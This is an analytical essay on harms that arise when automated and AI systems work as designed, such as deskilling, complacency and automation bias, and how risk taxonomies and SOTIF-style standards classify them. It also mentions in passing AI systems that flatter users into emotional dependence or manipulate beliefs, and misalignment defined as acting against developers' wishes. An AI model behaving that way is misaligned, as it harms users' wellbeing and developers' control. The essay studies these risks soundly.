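# Hazards that arise when a system works as designed and is used as intended

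## What the hazard is and how to recognise it

A hazard of intended use is a source of harm that remains when a system meets its specification and is used as intended. It arises because people act differently once they have the system. A driver with lane-keeping assistance looks at the road less. A doctor whose software marks suspicious tissue searches the rest of the image less closely and, after some years, may become less skilled at searching it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described such effects since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits, later in cars, and now in work with AI assistants and agents.

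Most of the terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Intended use is use that follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. The specification is the maker's statement of what the system should do, how well, and under which conditions. A fault is a defect or breakdown that makes the system depart from its specification.

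A system can meet its specification and still perform badly in a given case. For example, a monitor specified to catch 90% of cases still meets its specification when it misses one of the other 10%. The specification may also have gaps, which ISO (2022) lists among the causes of hazards that arise without a fault in its standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles (SOTIF). Under the ISO/IEC definition, a lost skill is not yet a harm because nobody is hurt until the skill is needed, whereas damage to a user's mental health would be a harm in itself.

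### A three-question test

An assessor can put three questions to an accident, or to one that somebody fears:

1. Did the system depart from its specification?
2. Did the user depart from the intended use?
3. Would the harm remain if both answers were no?

The hazard is one of intended use if the harm would still have happened with the system working as designed and the user using it as intended. This is obvious when there was no fault or misuse. The test is most useful when investigators find a broken part or a broken rule and stop looking. In these cases, the assessor assumes that the part had worked, or that the user had followed the manual, and works through the events again to see whether the harm still occurs.

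*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a failed partnership between people and automation. The automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. This grounding stemmed from a fault, since the ship would have stayed on course with working navigation. But if the crew had stopped checking the ship's position while the equipment still worked, that habit would have left the ship just as exposed to an error within the equipment's stated accuracy. An assessor should record the habit as a separate hazard.

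### Two baselines

In an invented hospital, nurses' rounds catch 80% of the patients whose condition is deteriorating. The hospital buys a monitor that catches 90%. If nurses and monitor miss patients independently of each other, and the rounds stay as they were, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%, of these patients. The monitor's maker bases its safety argument on that figure.

Once the monitor proves reliable, the nurses look less closely on their rounds. They still make every round on time and complete every chart, as the instructions require, but the rounds now catch 30% of problems. The rounds miss 70% and the monitor misses 10%, so the share missed by both is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or 7%. The monitor meets its specification and the nurses follow their instructions, but patients still come to harm from problems the old rounds would have caught.

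A 7% miss rate is better than the hospital's rate before it had the monitor, but worse than the rate the safety argument was based on. Out of 1,000 deteriorating patients, the hospital used to miss 200 and now misses 70, which is 130 fewer. But it was expected to miss only 20, so the actual number is 50 higher, or three and a half times what was expected.

An administrator deciding whether to keep the monitor needs the comparison with no monitor, while someone judging the safety case needs the comparison with 2%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Other decisions may also depend on the 2%. For example, the hospital may have cut its night staff because of it.

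In general, if rounds catch a share *r* and the monitor a share *m*, the share missed is (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). A weaker monitor changes the verdict:

| Rounds catch | Missed with a 90% monitor | Missed with a 70% monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (unchanged) | 2% | 6% |
| 30% (relaxed) | 7% | 21% |
| 0% (abandoned) | 10% | 30% |

With the 90% monitor, the miss rate stays below the original 20% however much people relax their checking. With the 70% monitor, the same relaxation leaves patients slightly worse off than before the purchase, and the break-even point is when rounds catch a third. As long as the misses are independent, reduced checking can cancel the whole benefit only where the system alone does worse than the people did alone.

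That rule holds while the monitor is running. If planned maintenance takes it out of service for a day, and the nurses have lost so much practice that they catch only 30% even when they try, they miss 70% that day, compared with 20% before the monitor was installed. Taking the monitor away doesn't restore the nurses' earlier performance, and a hospital that didn't measure its rounds before installation can't find out afterwards what that performance was.

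The 2% figure also assumes that the monitor and the nurses miss patients independently, which is often doubtful. If both tend to miss patients with faint signs, the combined miss rate can rise from 2% towards 10% even though the nurses' rounds haven't changed. An assessor who finds a rate of 7% in practice cannot attribute it to less vigilant nurses without measuring the rounds separately.

### How people respond, and how soon

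The nurses' relaxation is an example of behavioural adaptation, a change in how people act that is caused by a new system but not intended by its designers. It takes several forms and may begin only after a short trial has ended.

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because they feel safer, which cancels part of a safety gain. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This can begin the first time the driver uses the brakes, if they notice the difference at once, or develop over weeks or months.

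Automation complacency means checking a system less once it has seemed reliable, and it tends to grow over weeks of uneventful use. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found that trust mostly rose with familiarity; in one study of everyday driving, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do secondary tasks with the system on as when driving manually. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, suggests that drivers given cars for a four-week study may still have been in a "novelty" phase, before over-reliance sets in.

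Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contradictory information. It can appear quickly, even within a single experiment. *Lessons Lost* (2021) describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

Deskilling happens when people lose an ability through lack of practice because a system does the work. It takes months or years. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions clinicians whose tumour detection in colonoscopy was lower after several months of AI assistance.

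Emotional dependence is an attachment to a conversational system that the user finds hard to do without. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) discuss it as a form of addiction and connect it with loneliness and distress in the user, and with flattery and a humanlike manner in the system. How long it takes to develop is less certain, but since it builds through repeated conversation, weeks seem a reasonable minimum to plan for.

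### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced much of this to how engineers divide work between people and machines. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which in practice means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over manual control requires skill that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and little disturbance, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may take over as a beginner. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong and the remedy calls for unusual actions. The operator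 also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Vigilance studies have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If the engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

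Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016) write in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that drivers have difficulty noticing and understanding a limit that the system rarely reaches. On a ward with 20 deteriorating patients a year, a monitor that detects 90% of them misses two a year, while one that detects 99% misses one every five years, and most of the nurses will never see it happen.

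*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and Bainbridge did not estimate how much skill or attention would be lost. Some of its evidence even counts against such a loss. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. In a study by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An assessor therefore has to check whether people relax, not assume that they will. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in the workplace. It argues that agents that propose next steps and take the initiative lead workers to hand over their judgement faster than passive automation did.

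### Three meanings of "misuse"

The test depends on whether the user departed from the intended use. Such a departure is usually called "misuse", a word with three established meanings.

In AI safety, "misuse" generally means malicious use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse alongside misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and proposes countering misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from threat actors. Bengio and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of "misuse" by writing "malicious use".

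Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean relying on automation so heavily that a person fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. They also defined disuse and abuse. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly after false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is. If 10 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating, and a monitor catches nine but also sounds for 5% of the other 990, nurses hear about 50 false alarms and nine true ones, and may well stop listening. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product. Bainbridge made a similar complaint, and Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

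"Misuse" has a third sense in safety standards. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. In its road-vehicle standard, ISO excludes use intended to cause harm and lists overconfidence in the system as a possible cause of such misuse.

The nurse who looks less closely because the monitor has been reliable is misusing it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but not in the AI safety sense. Under the standards, whether this is misuse depends on what the instructions require, which is a weakness in the test. ISO gives the example of a hands-free motorway assistant that requires the driver to monitor it continuously. A driver who falls asleep has committed "indirect misuse", which means misuse that makes an accident harder to avoid or more severe without causing the system's own hazardous behaviour.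 By the same reasoning, a maker could write "remain attentive at all times" in the manual and turn every lapse of attention into a departure from the intended use, so that no hazard of intended use would ever appear in the assessment.

It is better to ask whether an ordinary user, making an honest effort, could have done what the instructions required. By this test, a driver whose attention drifts after forty uneventful minutes is still using the system as intended, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies to everyone. Texting at the wheel is foreseeable misuse, because drivers can refrain from it. Makers may object that this test excuses careless users, and assessors will disagree about some cases, such as a tired driver on a long night journey. Such disagreement need not delay the assessment, because ISO/IEC require drafters of standards to consider both the intended use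 and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and advise designers to take known human behaviour into account even where the supplier thinks the customer is using the product wrongly.

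## How AI risk taxonomies classify it

Suppose a clinician performs colonoscopies with an AI aid that marks suspicious growths. The aid meets its specification, and the clinician uses it as the maker intended. Some months later, the clinician finds fewer growths without the aid than before it was introduced, a decline that researchers have reported among real endoscopists. This is a hazard of intended use because it involves no malfunction or misuse.

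An assessor could discover the clinician's loss of skill at any of three points. The first is when a test shows that the clinician's unassisted performance has fallen, but no patient has been harmed. The second is when the aid is out of service for a day and the clinician misses a tumour they would once have found. The third is when the aid is running but misses a tumour, as its specification allows in a small share of cases, and the clinician misses it too.

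Four recent schemes treat these hazards differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws six mechanisms from recorded incidents: harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the broadest of the four, sorts most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reprints those subdomains for a survey of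 experts.

An assessor who applied each scheme's definitions to the clinician would get roughly this:

| Scheme | Skill has fallen, nobody harmed | Aid off, clinician misses a tumour | Aid on, both miss a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Systemic risk (human autonomy) | Systemic risk (human autonomy) | Malfunction, or systemic risk |
| Google DeepMind | No clear place | Structural risk, on a loose reading | Mistake |
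| Hoffmann | Excluded | Doubtful; integration harm at most | AI failure and failure of human oversight |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance, or loss of agency | Overreliance | Lack of capability, or overreliance |

### Why the case lands where it does

Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias and loss of skill under "risks to human autonomy", one of two headings within systemic risks, alongside labour-market impacts. They also mention remedies that others have suggested, such as testing employees periodically or running reliance drills, which plant errors in a system's output to see whether users catch them.

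Bengio and colleagues' "systemic risks" works as a residual category. Job losses and a clinician's declining ability to spot disease have little in common except that neither involves an attack or a malfunction. The word "systemic" also suggests an effect on society as a whole, while the clinician's loss of skill can happen in a single clinic. Bengio and colleagues describe the society-wide version, in which many individual losses add up to broader harm, as "highly speculative", but they describe the evidence for automation bias in work with generative AI as accumulating. A reader who goes by the heading could easily apply the doubts about society-wide harm to the individual clinician. Their scope is also limited to general-purpose AI, so they can use a single-purpose medical aid as evidence about how people behave, but they do not set out to assess the aid itself.

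The case fits Google DeepMind's scheme least well. Nobody intends harm, which rules out misuse, and the aid does not knowingly act against its developer's wishes, which rules out misalignment. A mistake requires outputs that directly cause harm, so it covers only the third moment. The remaining category is structural risks, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent the harm. A clinician might have kept the skill by doing every tenth procedure without the aid, in which case the harm is not structural on a strict reading. It becomes structural if the hospital's schedule leaves no room for unaided procedures, because the clinician can't fix that alone.

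This gap is deliberate. The paper states that its four areas are not exhaustive, and it covers only harms severe enough to affect humanity significantly, so a missed tumour is outside its scope. It sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones unlikely, and structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create. The four headings become a problem when someone uses them for a hospital's risk register and assumes that they cover everything.

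CSET's "integration harm" comes closest to the definition used here. Hoffmann applies the term to systems that cause harm while functioning as intended, without any attack, misuse or harmful purpose. One example is ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire in Chicago. After the police adopted it, dispatches to suspected gunfire doubled to about 70 a day. Officers took longer to reach the scene of emergency calls because a limited number of them had to respond to the detector's alerts as well.

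The clinician still falls outside the study at the first moment, because Hoffmann excludes harms that do not appear as discrete incidents and lists the effect of overreliance on education among them. The second moment is an incident, but CSET's framework also requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, and the aid was switched off that day. Only the third moment clearly qualifies. An analyst would probably classify it as an AI failure combined with a failure of human oversight, and the record would not include the months of lost practice.

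Hoffmann's oversight category does capture some behavioural adaptation. NarxCare is software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Many US states require doctors to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences now follow the scores so closely that some patients who need medication go without it. An assessor who looks only for excessive trust would miss these doctors, because they adapted out of fear and not, like the clinician, because the aid was reliable.

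The MIT Repository has the two closest entries. "Overreliance and unsafe use" includes material dependence on AI, emotional attachment to it, the exploitation of trust by criminals, and the use of AI in emergencies it is unsuited to. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions and may become "cognitively enfeebled". Neither description fits exactly, because the clinician still makes every decision but has lost a perceptual skill.

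A category is also useful only if people choose it. In a test for *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, the study of workplace AI agents, 26 workers classified 130 risks under three taxonomies. With the Repository, 52% of their choices went to a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor in the group said it emphasised the technical failure over the danger to patients. This is weak evidence against the Repository, because the researchers were comparing it with their own taxonomy, and many of the test cases may really have been failures. The reported success rates, 97.7% for the researchers' taxonomy and 96.9% for the Repository, also differed by only one classification in 130. Still, the result suggests that when an AI system is involved in a harm, people tend to look for a fault in the system.

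### The dispute over accidents and misuse

Discussions of AI risk long divided it into accidents, where a system does something nobody wanted, and misuse, where a person uses one to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions, and how those conditions shape the technology. Dafoe later became one of the many co-authors of Google DeepMind's scheme, whose fourth area is structural risks.

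David Krueger criticized the "accident vs. misuse" dichotomy in a 2023 post. If developers release a system they know is dangerous because a rival is about to release one, any resulting harm is hardly an accident, but it isn't misuse either.

Both objections apply to the clinician's case, where the causes also begin long before the last step. But Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Krueger were mainly concerned with large actors, either states whose deterrents AI might unsettle or companies in a race. The third category that came out of the dispute therefore covered arms races, concentrated power and unemployment, for which the natural remedies are treaties and laws. Explaining a hazard that arises between one tool and one user also requires the longer causal chain that the critics asked for, but on a much smaller scale. Parasuraman and Riley described a chain of this kind, which they called "misuse".

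### How much attention it gets

The most direct evidence that these hazards are neglected comes from Chalkidis and Søgaard, who searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, and 10 concerned effects on users' cognition or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They also searched the technical documents that seven developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. The developers covered discrimination, harmful content and malicious use from early on, but rarely mentioned deskilling or addiction.

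The figures depend on the search terms. The published terms for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". "Over-reliance" counts towards addiction, and neither "automation bias" nor "complacency" appears, so the search could miss a paper on automation bias among radiologists. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked by hand whether the hits in company documents were relevant, but there were too many conference papers to do the same, and they present the results as trends. They also did not search human-factors journals, which publish much of the research on how people work with machines. Even so, these errors are too small to close the gap. If the search had missed nine relevant papers for each one it found, the true total would be 100, or about 0.6% of the papers.

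Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the neglect partly to what they call tangibility. A tester can recognise a violent image or a slur in a single output, but can recognise deskilling only by following a person over time. This is their own view, which they did not test, but it matches the reason the clinician drops out of CSET's count, since a slow decline produces no single event to report.

Frontier safety frameworks, the plans companies publish for managing the risks of their most capable models, have a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Most of these plans focus on what a model can do. Under its framework, for example, Google DeepMind checks whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and adds security and deployment safeguards if it is.

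The 2025 versions cover a short list of dangers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's of May 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that carries out AI research. Google DeepMind's of September 2025 covered mostly the same dangers and added harmful manipulation. This addition came closest to covering an effect on the user, but it concerns models that someone could use to change people's beliefs on a large scale. None of the three set a threshold for users who check less or lose a skill. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should read the version in force. A new capability threshold would not help much, because a test of the model alone cannot detect the clinician's decline.

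When researchers do ask about the hazard, they often find it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* reports that "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee AI, made up 21.3% of 8,356 risk scenarios, second only to erroneous actions by the agent. In most of these scenarios, the worker had stopped questioning or checking the agent's output, and in 97% the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one.

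A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, wrote all the scenarios, so this result does not show that a fifth of workplace AI risk is loss of skill. The researchers gave the model 2,078 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked for up to five risks per task. The prompt described a framework with a layer for human interaction, and the paper's account of that layer mentions over-reliance, so some of the scenarios may only repeat what was in the prompt. The same model also sorted the scenarios into categories.

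To check plausibility, 45 workers rated scenarios from their own jobs, giving an average score of 4.03 out of 5. Each worker saw ten scenarios, and there were ten jobs, so the check covered about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total. A plausible scenario may also be rare. The researchers warn that the shares describe their collection and do not estimate how often these risks occur at work. For an assessor, the study is most useful as a list of prompts, because it shows what loss of skill might look like in 209 occupations.

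Human experts are more divided. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked 20th for severity.

Part of the difference may come from who answered. All the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 111 claimed it for overreliance. The severity scale probably matters too, because its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss, discrimination, civil rights and privacy, but not lost skill. An expert who worried about the clinician had to rate the eventual deaths or costs instead. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may not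 fully capture some of the experts' concerns. They recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, which the scale also didn't cover, and left that risk out of their main charts.

The scale was adapted partly from CSET's earlier framework for AI harm, which also underlies Hoffmann's six mechanisms, so the two results are not independent evidence that the hazard is minor. A definition of harm built around recorded events helped keep gradual losses out of the incident count and may also have lowered their rank in the survey.

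Although the experts ranked "Overreliance and unsafe use" 20th, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, even assuming sensible precautions. That figure calls for caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The category is also so broad that nobody can tell how many participants had a case like the clinician's in mind.

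### Is a separate class redundant?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for another class. "Structural" and "systemic" already describe harms without a culprit, and the MIT Repository has an entry for overreliance. The field already has so many categories that someone has had to reconcile 74 frameworks. Another class would also create new borderline cases, and arguing over how to label them takes time away from testing.

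The best answer comes from Google DeepMind's own reason for its four areas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks so that those in the same area call for similar countermeasures. By that standard, a class is worth having if it changes who tests for what, and for the clinician it does:

| If the case counts as | Who would test | What they would test |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | The developer's security staff | Whether an attacker could turn the aid to harm |
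| Malfunction or mistake | The maker | How often the aid misses a growth |
| Systemic or structural risk | Governments and professional bodies | Whether skills are declining across the profession |
| Hazard of intended use | The maker and the hospital | How well clinicians find growths without the aid, before and after its introduction |

The countermeasures differ as well. For mistakes, the paper recommends more capable AI, avoiding situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on the AI's actions, and deployment in stages. A more capable aid could make the clinician's position worse because, as Bainbridge argued, operators get less practice when a system needs their help less often. Automatic checks may catch the aid's errors, but they don't help a clinician working without it. Deployment in stages would help only if someone measured the clinicians' performance at each stage, and a team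 that had classified the case as a mistake would have no reason to do so.

Classifying it as "structural risk" has the opposite drawback. It assigns the problem to lawmakers and professional standards bodies, even though a single hospital could run the necessary test next month with its own staff. National action may still be needed if many hospitals have the same problem, but someone has to measure it in individual hospitals first.

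Labelling the hazard does not reduce it by itself. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a systemic risk, but they also relay a suggestion from others that organisations test employees periodically. A hospital that lists "overreliance" in its risk register, names a person responsible and schedules a test of staff working without the system would gain nothing more from a taxonomy that gave the hazard its own class.

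This class of hazard matters most where nobody is responsible for the residual category. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues pointed out that organisations that deploy AI can ignore effective measures against overreliance, and have incentives to do so. The maker of a clinical aid may never see how clinicians perform once the aid is switched off. The deployer and the maker can each reasonably assume that the other, or a regulator, is responsible.

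This is an argument about incentives, and comparing hospitals that list the hazard separately with hospitals that don't would be a fair test of it. In the meantime, an assessor who has to use one of the four schemes can keep its categories and mark the entry as a hazard of intended use. The assessor should also record who will measure the human response, and when.

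## Writing the hazard down with safety engineering methods

A good hazard entry lets someone unfamiliar with the system learn what could go wrong, what would trigger it and what to measure. Engineers already have methods for writing these entries, and the methods for road vehicles deal most directly with harm that occurs without a fault. They work fairly well for a driver who stops watching the road, but less well for one who obeys every instruction but starts to drive faster, or who gradually loses steering skill. An assessor has to add lines to the entry to cover these cases.

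### Why carmakers needed a second standard

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, aims to prevent harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what each fault could do to the car and rate the result on three scales, described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, rated from E1 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the fault matters. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D for the highest risks, or the label QM ("quality management") if the risk is too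 low for any level.

The method assumes, as ISO states, that the intended functionality is safe and that danger comes from departing from it. This assumption fails for systems that use sensors to interpret the road. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a highway. A search for faults would find nothing because no part has broken.

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers these cases. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 for the lower levels of automation and the full standard in 2022 for all levels. The standard deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance. It also covers displays and controls that leave the user confused, overloaded or inattentive, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes faults, cyberattacks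 and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

The same event can be rated differently under the two standards. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a hands-off driving feature that switches on where it shouldn't. Under ISO 26262, they rated the safety goal QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis, they rated the event S2 and C2, meaning severe injuries and a situation that drivers can normally control, which called for further assessment of the remaining risk. Both analyses depend on what the driver does, so both could be wrong if the driver has stopped paying attention.

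### The SOTIF procedure

A triggering condition is a specific circumstance, such as low sun, that activates an insufficiency. With that term, the steps of the procedure, listed in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), are as follows:

1. **Specify the function (Clause 5).** Engineers describe what the system should do, where it may operate, what it expects of the driver, and its known limits.
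2. **Identify and evaluate hazards (Clause 6).** They work out how the car could behave dangerously, rate the results, and set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre.
3. **Find insufficiencies and triggering conditions (Clause 7).** They look for limits in the sensors, algorithms and specification, and for the circumstances that would expose them.
4. **Analyse foreseeable misuse (Clause 7.3.4).** They ask how ordinary drivers might depart from the intended use.
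5. **Modify the design (Clause 8).** They can improve the system, restrict where it works, hand control to the driver, or make misuse harder. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis.
6. **Verify and validate (Clauses 9 to 12).** They test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.
7. **Monitor the system in use (Clause 13).** They watch for problems on the road and resolve them.

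*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies the preliminary version to a generic system that drives a car on motorways but can ask the driver to take over. It identifies four hazards, 59 triggering events from the system's own limits, 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. In one scenario, the lane markings disappear and the system follows the car ahead, whose driver is swerving. One countermeasure is to compare that car's path with nearby landmarks. The analysis included no simulation or road tests, so it shows how many entries the method can generate but not how well the countermeasures work.

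The chain from insufficiency to harm can include the driver. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. Harm occurs only if the assistant steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. ISO counts the camera's failure as a second functional insufficiency. A carmaker therefore can't treat inattention as solely the driver's problem, because a system that can't prevent it, or detect and mitigate it, is itself insufficient.

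### The four scenario areas

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Becker and colleagues number the areas as follows; the examples are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: clear markings in good light | Area 2: worn markings on a bend |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd road layout that the system happens to handle | Area 3: a combination of glare and roadworks that nobody has considered |

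The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Analysis, simulation and road tests uncover scenarios in Area 3, which then move to Area 2. Engineers change the system's design or restrict its use until it handles these scenarios safely, which moves them to Area 1. They don't need to search for scenarios in Area 4. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed doubted that Area 3 could be emptied, and any scenarios left there are part of the residual risk. Burton and McDermid (2023) add in *Closing the gaps* that ISO gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many unknown triggering conditions may remain.

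Behavioural adaptation can move a scenario in the opposite direction. Suppose engineers assign a slow drift on a straight road to Area 1 because any attentive driver will correct it. If drivers later pay less attention, the same drift becomes hazardous, although neither the car nor the road has changed. Unless someone is measuring drivers' attention, the scenario moves directly to Area 3.

Becker and colleagues built a list of 210 scenario variables, drawing partly on decades of US records of fatal crashes. Those records are good for finding hazards such as swaying trailers and unlit pedestrians, but they mostly describe people driving without automation, so they can't show how drivers will behave after a year of using it.

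### Where the driver's response fits

In its standard, ISO lists a driver's lack of attention while using a partly automated system as an example of a relevant hazard. It counts as indirect misuse, like falling asleep at the wheel or unbuckling a seat belt. Direct misuse, by contrast, can cause the system itself to behave dangerously, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign.

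The ISO standard's approach also covers some gradual changes. *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) draws on the standard and classifies reduced attentiveness from prolonged use or monotonous driving as indirect misuse. ISO also notes that triggering conditions can build up gradually.

A driver who follows every instruction but goes faster is harder to classify. Suppose the driver used to cruise at 110 km/h and now cruises at 125, within both the speed limit and the system's permitted range. This is intended use, so it is neither direct nor indirect misuse. ISO also defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. If the system keeps the car perfectly in its lane and the driver then can't stop in time for a queue of traffic, the system has done nothing hazardous. The extra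 speed enters the analysis only when the system also makes an error, as a factor that makes the crash more severe.

Loss of skill poses a similar problem. A driver who has steered little for a year because of lane centring may correct a drift too late. This reduces controllability, just as indirect misuse does, but the driver has used the system as the maker intended. The same driver could even crash in a hired car that doesn't have the system. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines abuse as use by a driver who is incapable of driving when needed, and places abuse outside SOTIF. Read literally, this would exclude the worst cases, because a driver who had become incapable by using the system as intended would be abusing it.

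Field monitoring could catch both changes. Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, covers the period after drivers have the function and includes topics for observation and a process for resolving issues. This outline allows a carmaker to track speed, attention or steering skill. However, the standard's introduction uses "SOTIF incidents" as its example of what to monitor during use. A slow change in habits may produce no incident for years, and a carmaker that counts only incidents would then notice it late. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so an assessor should check which edition applies.

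Analysts can also classify too much as misuse. In Patel and Jung's simulator procedure, the car warns the driver at 6.04 seconds and asks the driver to take over at 7.96 seconds. A driver who needs 1.77 seconds or more after that request counts as misusing the system. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over from a system that had been driving the car on a motorway. The two situations differ, partly because Patel and Jung's driver receives an earlier warning. Still, if many attentive drivers would miss the threshold, recording their delay as "misuse" would encourage the carmaker to write sterner instructions even though the car needs to give drivers more time.

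### Two other methods

Medical-device makers use a pair of standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management: the maker traces how a hazard could lead, through a sequence of events, to a situation in which someone is exposed to harm. The maker must then control the risk and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. IEC 62366-1 covers usability and divides use into three kinds:

- Correct use is normal use without a use error.
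- A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected.
- Abnormal use is a deliberate violation that the maker cannot reasonably prevent through the design of the user interface.

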